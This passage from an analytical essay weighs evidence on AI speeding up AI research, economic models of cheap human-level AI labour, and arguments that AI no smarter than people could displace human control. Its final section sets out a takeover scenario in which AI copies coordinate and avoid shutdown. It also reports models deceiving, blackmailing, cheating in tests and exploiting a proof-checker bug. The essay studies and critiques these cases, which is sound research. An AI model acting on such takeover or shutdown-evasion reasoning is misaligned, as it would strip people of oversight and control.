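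OpenAI expects both kinds of bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). It thinks tasks that resist automation could take up a growing share of researchers' time, and a shortage of computing power could matter more as other obstacles disappear. The best reply to Thorstad is that a bottleneck limits the size of a speed-up, and later systems may be able to remove it. A tenfold speed-up would be enough to produce Ord's decade of progress in a year.

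Thorstad also argues that large increases in inputs have brought modest increases in performance. Computing power has grown exponentially, while gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction have been closer to linear. For chess and Go, this may be an effect of the rating scale, since Elo ratings are logarithmic. The weather forecasting results are harder to explain this way, because an extra day of accurate forecasts is a natural unit and each one has required far more computing power than the last.

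The argument from modest performance gains has little force against a labour explosion, which would come from adding more AI researchers of the same quality. Bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could still slow or stop it.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

By late 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators had begun to measure how much of this research AI was doing. Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that the company's agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved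 writing code to run models for users.

These percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The percentages also don't measure how much faster research went. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* likewise notes that the rise in OpenAI's counts of research activity doesn't establish that science was moving faster.

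In a survey in the OpenAI report, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months. If that means six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is rough because it relies on researchers' beliefs about tools they use every day, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

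Most of the important ideas still came from people. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Infobae. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Two releases are too few to show a trend, but new ideas matter more to the argument than monitoring does, because Jones's model assumes that new ideas will get harder to find.

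The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more direct test of the feedback loop, which METR ran in July 2026. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a method that volunteers had been refining for nearly two years. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimated that human researchers need about $2,500 for each 1 per cent, so they would have gained roughly 4 per cent with $10,000.

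METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and developers have released much stronger models since. The experiment is still a useful corrective to the task percentages, because it measures improvement in AI training and accounts for the computing power the AI uses.

### Whether progress has sped up

A later METR investigation of Anthropic's overall progress found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the report that bears most directly on Thorstad's objection.

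The same data may also fit a less dramatic account. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then continued at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Moving to a larger model gives a one-off gain, whereas compounding should keep raising the rate. It will take several more models to tell which account is right.

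OpenAI's results show much less acceleration. Since August 2025 it has gained 16.4 points a year on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT gives both figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only 17 per cent higher, even though its researchers were using agents heavily by the autumn. Anthropic may have got more out of its agents, or the gains at OpenAI may not have reached finished models yet.

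Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around when developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several things changed around that time, including greater use of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. A fourth measure, based on coding problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

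### The fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models on its own computer code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent.

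On behalf of METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

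The curve does not show what caused the change. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, another pseudonymous LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once. On that account, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up and will not last.

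The slow early line also makes the ratio of seven look more impressive than it is. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI was improving its models mainly by other means. Users saw great progress that the curve barely shows. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

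Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises the related problem that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss also has an unknown floor, since no model can predict every token with certainty. Pachocki expects smaller gains in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that floor. A flattening loss curve could therefore hide rapid progress, as it did before 2026.

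Pachocki also makes a more speculative argument. OpenAI's models went quickly from contributing little to mathematics to producing one major result after another, and he thinks something similar is conceivable in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but researchers have sometimes missed simple insights for years. Such insights would help with Thorstad's problem that new ideas get harder to find, though an AI would still need computing power to test them.

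### The November forecasts

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

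The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecasts are only as good as such estimates. Their agreement adds little further support, since they were all responding to the same news.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts like these overestimate what AI can do outside benchmarks, where work is messier than in tests that a computer can mark. He measured the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 per cent reliability in the company's own work. That length grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's time horizon would predict, and the gap between the forecasts and the data was widening.

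Naam's evidence is compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because agents can greatly speed up a laboratory while people still direct them and correct their mistakes. But to replace the best researchers, agents would have to complete long projects alone. The slow growth in reliable task length is better evidence about whether they can do that than a twofold speed-up is. Still, a few months of data from one company cannot rule out a sudden improvement of the kind Pachocki describes.

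Neither of the group's milestones requires AI far more intelligent than the best human. AI that matched the best researchers could replace them if it were cheap enough, and a labour explosion could then begin.

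## An economy of cheap human-level AI workers

Research is a small part of the economy, and AI good enough to replace the best researchers could probably do most other desk work too. Suppose AI never thinks better than a person, but its owner can copy it like any other file and running it gets cheaper every year. The economist Robin Hanson has explored the possible consequences since 1994, when he argued in *If Uploads Come First* that copying people into computers would lower wages but raise total wealth.

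### Hanson's copied workers

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, from factories to education. Hanson counts machines that can do a person's job as labour, so L becomes human workers plus machine workers. As long as a machine worker costs more than it can earn, nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers pay for themselves, investors keep adding them until the last one earns only enough to cover the cost of its computer. A person in the same job earns no more than that, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

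The growth rate in this model is

g = (a + α × h + γ × c) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology (1 per cent a year), h is population growth (1.5 per cent), and c is the rate at which computer prices fall (35 per cent, which halves them every two years). With α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year. When machines can do every job, labour's exponent of 0.25 passes from people, whose numbers grow slowly, to computers. That makes α zero and γ 0.27, and growth jumps to 45 per cent. The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

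Over ten years, a wage of $40 an hour would fall to $1.25 while output rose about ninetyfold. People who owned a fixed share of the capital would become very rich, since their income would rise with output. In a version of the model where computers take over one type of job after another, Hanson finds that they could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. This assumes that people's advantage over computers is only three times as large in the harder jobs as in the easier ones, and that output per person grows by 22 per cent a year.

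Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) applies similar economics to brain emulations, or "ems", which an employer could train once and copy a million times. Hanson told Gizmodo that pay for each kind of job would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to make two good ems compete for the work. If training a lawyer cost $200,000, each of a million copies would have to earn back only 20 cents. Once employers can choose among scans of a thousand people, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost.

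He also expects the em economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could turn out workers as fast as they turn out machines. Today, extra machines add little without extra people to use them. Hanson bases the estimate partly on how long a factory takes to produce its own mass and partly on past growth rates. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he puts the doubling time of the economy at roughly a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Two past jumps in the growth rate are weak evidence for the size of a third. The earlier paper's figure of 18 months, which Hanson meant to be conservative, is a safer estimate.

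Very little of this growth comes from better minds. Ems have human psychology, and Hanson assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond minor adjustments. The typical em is about as able as a Nobel laureate or an Olympic champion, but only because employers mostly copy the few hundred most productive people. Hanson also doubts that running ems faster than human speed would add much to growth.

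Ordinary people would have to retire all at once. Hanson points out that they would start with all the capital, so as a group they would get rich very quickly. But many people own little besides their ability to work, and he warns that they would starve unless they had arranged insurance or some share of the wealth beforehand. The economist Bryan Caplan complains in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that only about 2 per cent of Hanson's book concerns biological humans, though he thinks the scenario, put in plain English, is very bright.

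Hanson expected emulations to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, but AI has moved far ahead of emulation. The economics still applies to AI, because the 2001 model requires only a machine that can do a person's job at a falling price.

### What a fourfold fall in cost would do

Genewein and colleagues foresee something similar by extending current trends. They call it cognitive industrialisation, in which the mental work that AI can do becomes a commodity that customers can buy cheaply from interchangeable suppliers. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better software cuts the computing needed to run a model of given ability to about a third. Together these cut the cost of a fixed piece of work by a factor of 4.5 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to four. The table applies that rate to their example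 of a $1 billion workload, and also to an AI worker costing $10 an hour.

| Years from now | $1 billion workload | $10-an-hour AI worker | The same worker for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $62.5 million | 63 cents | $1,250 |
| 4 | $3.9 million | 3.9 cents | $78 |
| 6 | $244,000 | 0.24 cents | $4.88 |
| 8 | $15,300 | 0.015 cents | 31 cents |
| 10 | $954 | 0.001 cents | 2 cents |

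A firm that can afford one such worker today could afford about a thousand in five years and a million in ten. Since 2023, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster than that, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on one estimate and 13 on another, though competition between suppliers explains part of the drop.

Genewein and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the best models stopped improving, because the fall in cost applies to what AI can already do. Their examples include AI translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Both were expensive in 2026, but if this trend continues, anyone could eventually commission such work for a few dollars.

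The actual savings may be smaller. Some work needs the newest and most expensive models, especially work against an opponent. As AI gets cheaper, attackers and defenders of computer networks both use more of it, so their bills may not fall. AI companies may also keep much of the new computing power for their own research.

The table also covers only the cost of computing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI produces. Suppose someone paid $40 an hour needs three minutes to check each hour of AI work, which adds $2. If the computing cost of that hour then falls from $10 to one cent, the total falls only from $12 to $2.01, and further savings on computing make almost no difference.

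### Why wages could rise before they collapse

In Hanson's simplest model, wages rise until machines can do every job, then fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the period before that point in more detail. They break all work into small tasks, rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, and assume automation spreads from the simplest to the most complex. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

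In a small example of the model, the economy has 100 workers and enough machines to do the work of 900 more. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is one half. Wages are scaled so that a worker earns 1 when there are no machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 200 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 360 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 692 | 4.3 |
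| 80% | 900 | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 1,000 | 1.0 |

At first, machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable. Once machines do more than about 70 per cent of tasks, too many people are crowding into too few tasks. At 90 per cent, people are no scarcer than machines, so a person's work pays only as much as a machine's, even though a tenth of all tasks still require a human.

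More machines would postpone the collapse. If there were enough to do the work of 9,900 people, the wage would be more than 18 times its starting level when 95 per cent of tasks were automated. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. Wages can rise forever if enough human tasks are always too complex to automate. But if the human brain limits how complex those tasks can be, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

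In their simulations, full automation within 5 to 20 years makes growth about ten times as fast as under business as usual. They also simulate a burst of automation that covers much office work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. In that scenario, wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. Slowing automation down can protect workers, but it sacrifices a growing share of output.

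Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that very rapid automation could undermine its own funding by cutting wages, because some of the savings needed for investment come from workers. They use "breakaway" for the point at which income from machines and AI workers generates enough savings to fund further automation. They find that near full automation, total labour income can shrink because there are fewer jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay would then be a poor measure of how workers as a whole were doing.

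### The tasks that hold back growth

Charles Jones, who devised the model of research behind the labour explosion, is more cautious about growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what to compute. He calls such tasks weak links because they limit how far output can rise.

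Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for how much weak links matter. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Other values give very different answers:

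| Work that becomes unlimited | s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but the last 5% | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At their preferred value, unlimited free cognitive labour makes the economy only about a fifth larger. That seems too low as a forecast, because the formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, which leaves displaced workers idle. In practice, many would move into work that machines could not do, raising output further.

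Their simulations of the coming decades do let workers move. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In the faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year. Their examples of work likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

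Jones expects AI to have a modest effect on growth over the medium term, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees. But the simulations extrapolate from past automation, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that their model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reason to aim research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests treating AI as a growing stock of digital workers, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model.

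Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do the last few kinds of ordinary work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it expects automation to happen earlier. Neither projection depends on AI becoming more intelligent than people.

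### If robots could do the rest

Most of the last few kinds of work that still need people are physical. If robots could do this work as well as people, it would no longer limit output, and machines could build more machines without waiting for human labour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, analyses an economy where enough computing power can do any job, including physical ones through robots. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. A person's wage then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If computers can do 99 times as much work as all the people in the economy, wages make up at most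 1 per cent of its income.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI, which seems to contradict Hanson. In the proof, a hypothetical group of workers withdraws to a zone without AI and produces what it used to produce. Since workers could always do that, they must earn at least as much in the wider economy. An AI worker might cost a cent an hour, but the goods AI workers made would also be cheap.

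The proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or other scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his case on this possibility. Suppose the exponents in the production equation are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies labour and capital a millionfold while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of

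1,000,000^(0.6 + 0.3 − 1) = 0.25

Better technology could cancel the loss by making everything four times as productive, so land matters little while technology is advancing quickly. Barnett expects progress to support wages for many years, then to slow as technology nears physical limits. He sees about a one-in-three chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and about a two-in-three chance within a century, though people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Hanson's 2001 model assumes that expanding every input together brings diminishing returns, which has much the same effect as a fixed supply of land.

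Restrepo finds that wages on the way to full automation depend on what limits its spread. If computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the software is missing, each breakthrough can automate a whole occupation at once, and wages drop suddenly when workers lose the last task that only they could do.

All this depends on robots being able to do every essential job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks to Restrepo's analysis and finds that human labour can remain important if no amount of computing can automate even one essential task. A limited supply of computing could have the same result if automating the task required too much of it.

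### Trade, taste and human service

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even if AI is better at everything, it makes sense for AI to concentrate on what it does best and leave the rest to people. Barnett accepts the principle but replies that it guarantees people only some work, not a wage they can live on. If the computing power needed for an hour of bookkeeping would earn $5 elsewhere, nobody will pay a human bookkeeper more than $5 an hour. The bookkeeper may do well if computing is scarce and has very valuable uses, but if it is abundant, the job will survive at a wage that may not cover food.

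Restrepo adds that people cannot specialise in bottleneck work indefinitely. As computing power grows, the tasks left to people start to hold everything else back, so those tasks become more valuable until they are worth automating.

Demand for service by humans is harder to dismiss. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. In Hanson's model, if work that only people can do keeps a fifth of labour's original importance, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages would fall by 80 per cent if the change came all at once, but they would rise with output and recover in a little over five years.

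Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human when the machine was far better. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from better medical care because it lacked a human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a religious service or a live concert, where a person's presence is part of what people come for. If customers value that presence for its own sake, computing can't replace it, and the ceiling on wages no longer applies to those jobs. It is unclear whether there would be enough of them to employ most people.

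### How different the world would be

The American economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. At the 45 per cent in Hanson's model, it would grow more in 18 months than it now does in 30 years. Unless there was strong demand for human service, few people could live on wages, and most would live on investments, public payments or the generosity of others. Hanson's model doesn't require any mind to be more capable than the best human, so if it is even roughly right, the second premise of the argument being tested is false.

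The models with weak links also give a reason to reject the premise, though a weaker one. If AI took over all cognitive labour and the economy grew by only a fifth, the gain would equal about nine years of ordinary growth. Yet working life would change enormously, because machines would be doing work that now earns half of all labour income, and tens of millions of office workers would need other jobs or other means of support.

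A defender of the premise would have to argue that human-level AI will stay expensive, that people will have to check nearly everything it does, or that everyone it displaces will find work in jobs it cannot do, without great upheaval. Any of these could be true, especially in the early years. But they depend on costs, robots and the labour market, and a limit on how intelligent a mind can become would not make them more likely.

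## How AI no smarter than people could displace human control

People who no longer earned most of the world's income might also lose much of their say over how societies work. Several writers argue that humans could lose control to AI of roughly human ability, though most accounts involve a superintelligence. Such AI might become numerous enough to overpower humanity, make people so unnecessary that institutions stopped serving them, or let a small group seize power without anyone else's cooperation. If any of these could happen, the second premise of the argument under test is false, because a world outside most people's control would differ greatly from the present.

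### A population to rival humanity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument from numbers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Creating a human-level AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
2. The developer could therefore use the training hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies.
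3. The copies could earn money and pay for more hardware, until their numbers and resources rivalled humanity's.
4. They would share the aim of displacing people and would act on it together.
5. People would be unable to shut them down in time.

Therefore the copies could take control from humanity.

Karnofsky does not defend the fourth step. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason", and argues that they could win if they did.

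The second step rests on a short calculation, with inputs from a study by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that computers perform, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that the same computing could run for a year is

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million

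Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million, which is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies don't sleep, so they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people with 40-hour weeks. He also supposes each might be as skilled as a well-paid scientist or engineer, which is better than a typical person but well within the human range.

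The result depends on estimates of the compute needed to train the model and to run each copy. Cotra's central estimate for running a copy is ten times higher, and that change alone would cut the population to 32 million. If training took 10²⁸ FLOP, the original estimate for running a copy would give about 3 million. Karnofsky notes that using Cotra's central estimates throughout would give more copies than he claims, so Cotra's central estimate for training must also be much higher.

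This has an odd consequence. The easier human-level AI is to create, the fewer copies its developer can run on the training hardware.

### How many copies today's hardware could run

If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, its developer will probably have trained it with much less than 10³⁰ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), the hardware OpenAI then had for running models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ FLOP would take about 270 years. A better version of the calculation would start from the hardware companies have for running AI.

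Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and used two methods to convert that output into a number of human workers. If people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, the output was equivalent to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do a software task that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

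Epoch AI also divided the computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and got only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky does the same kind of calculation, but his lower estimate of the computing power each worker needs would give about 1.2 million. The most serious criticism of his numbers is that reasonable methods give results that differ by a factor of 70 for the same hardware.

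Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a newer estimate for the whole industry. They calculated how many chips manufacturers could build with the specialised memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of AI agents each chip could run. For the most capable models, the result is 33 to 171 million agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

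| Estimate | Hardware | Copies running at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | One future training run, spread over a year | 317 million | 1.3 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's hardware for running models | Not estimated | 7 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026, best models | Chips from three years of memory shipments | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026, a cheaper model | The same chips | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

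The industry as a whole could therefore soon run an AI population as large as the one Karnofsky describes, but no single developer could, because rival companies in several countries will own the chips and need some of them for training. Today's agents also can't do everything a person can, and a human-level AI might need more computing power per copy than they do.

These limits may not last long. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose much faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity grew 4.6-fold every year, 7 million workers would become 300 million in about two and a half years. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of such estimates, quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that there might be 100 million human-equivalents once AGI arrives.

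Karnofsky's third step is less certain, because a large workforce does not automatically produce great wealth. A company that gained 100 million employees in a year would struggle to find them useful work, and many of their projects would have to wait for factories, experiments or customers. Li and Bye say demand may not keep up, which could leave a glut of AI agents. But an AI population would not need to be fully employed to control a large share of the economy.

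### Whether the copies would act together

A very large population of AIs would be no threat if its members had no common purpose. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, discusses how one might arise in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He reports that models have deceived, blackmailed and cheated during tests, and he thinks some future model could become destructive in a persistent, organised way. But he rejects the claim that training must produce AI that seeks power. Models learn many human-like personalities from the text they train on, and in his experience they do not single-mindedly pursue one goal.

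Copies of one model could all have the same fault, but they would not necessarily act together. In the simulated conference described earlier, some agents exploited a bug in the proof checker while others objected and tried to alert the organisers.

People can also watch human-level AI far more closely than any government can watch its citizens. A developer can record everything a model writes and test the same model thousands of times in slightly different situations. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He points out that people in revolutions can go quickly from obeying to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

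The argument that AIs no smarter than people could revolt together may tacitly assume more than human ability. No group of 300 million people has ever planned a revolt in secret, so AIs that had to exchange messages to plan one would need to be much better conspirators than people. However, near-identical copies might not need to exchange messages. If one copy would turn against people in a certain situation, the rest probably would too. This similarity also helps people monitor the AIs, because testing one copy could show how all of them might behave.

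Another objection is that AI depends on people to supply its data centres with electricity, spare parts and new chips. Karnofsky grants that the threat of being switched off would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find some way to make itself safe from shutdown, perhaps with the help of human allies. He also doesn't think that running only a few AIs would remove the danger. It might even increase it, because a single AI that escaped control could make many copies of itself and would face little competition for computing power. AIs could also depend on people without being under their control, just as kings depended on farmers for food but still ruled them. AIs that still needed human engineers would have a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to give them any say in decisions.

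Many companies and governments will have AI, so a hostile group might face equally capable opponents. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs on every side joined forces against people. That is true, but it makes the fourth step harder, because models with different training and owners would all have to choose the same side. Karnofsky makes a good case that human-level AI could be strong enough to take control, but gives much less reason to think that the AIs would be united enough to do it.

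### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's essay also gives the best-known description of a large AI population, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each AI in it is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. Its developer can run millions of instances, which take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines 50 million geniuses who can take ten mental steps for every one of ours, and asks how a national security adviser should assess them.

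The imagined country of 50 million AIs combines numbers, speed and quality. Its size is realistic, since 50 million falls within Li and Bye's range for the end of 2027. At ten times human speed, the AIs would do as much thinking as 500 million people, and at 100 times, as much as five billion. But they would also be far more capable than any living scientist or statesman, so they would be superintelligent in the ordinary sense of the word.

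Even if the 50 million were merely competent professionals who thought ten times as fast as people, they could put many office workers out of a job, and they would finish a year's planning in about five weeks. They might win many contests that favor whoever acts first. A government that controlled them could use them to read and sort far more of its citizens' messages than its human officials could.

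Other conclusions would be much weaker if AI were no smarter than people. Amodei compares a country without powerful AI to mice at war with humans, constantly outsmarted. That comparison depends on a gap in intelligence, since mice already outnumber people in many places and would still lose if they thought ten times as fast. He also worries that powerful AI might find ways to undermine nuclear deterrence, which would probably take discoveries that the world's best military researchers have failed to make. Fifty million fast AIs with the skill of human professionals might eventually make those discoveries, but nobody could count on it.

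AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a similar combination. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million AIs at 50 times human speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. That also amounts to the thinking of 50 million people, but the AIs in this forecast are superintelligent. Readers of such forecasts can easily attribute effects of the AIs' greater intelligence to their number and speed.

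### Institutions that no longer need people

Human control could also fade without any AI turning hostile. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
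3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Power in one system brings power in the others, so a loss of influence in one tends to spread.

Therefore people could permanently lose the ability to shape their own future, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

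Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labour. If AI made the economy ten times larger and household spending only doubled, people could buy twice as much but would direct only 14 per cent of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people can't afford necessities.

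States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Their main evidence for what happens without this need comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue. Because these governments don't depend on taxing their citizens, they can ignore them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same.

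The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs that ruined everyone who held them usually died out with their believers, which limited how harmful a lasting culture could be. AI could keep such beliefs going without human believers. As a small early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

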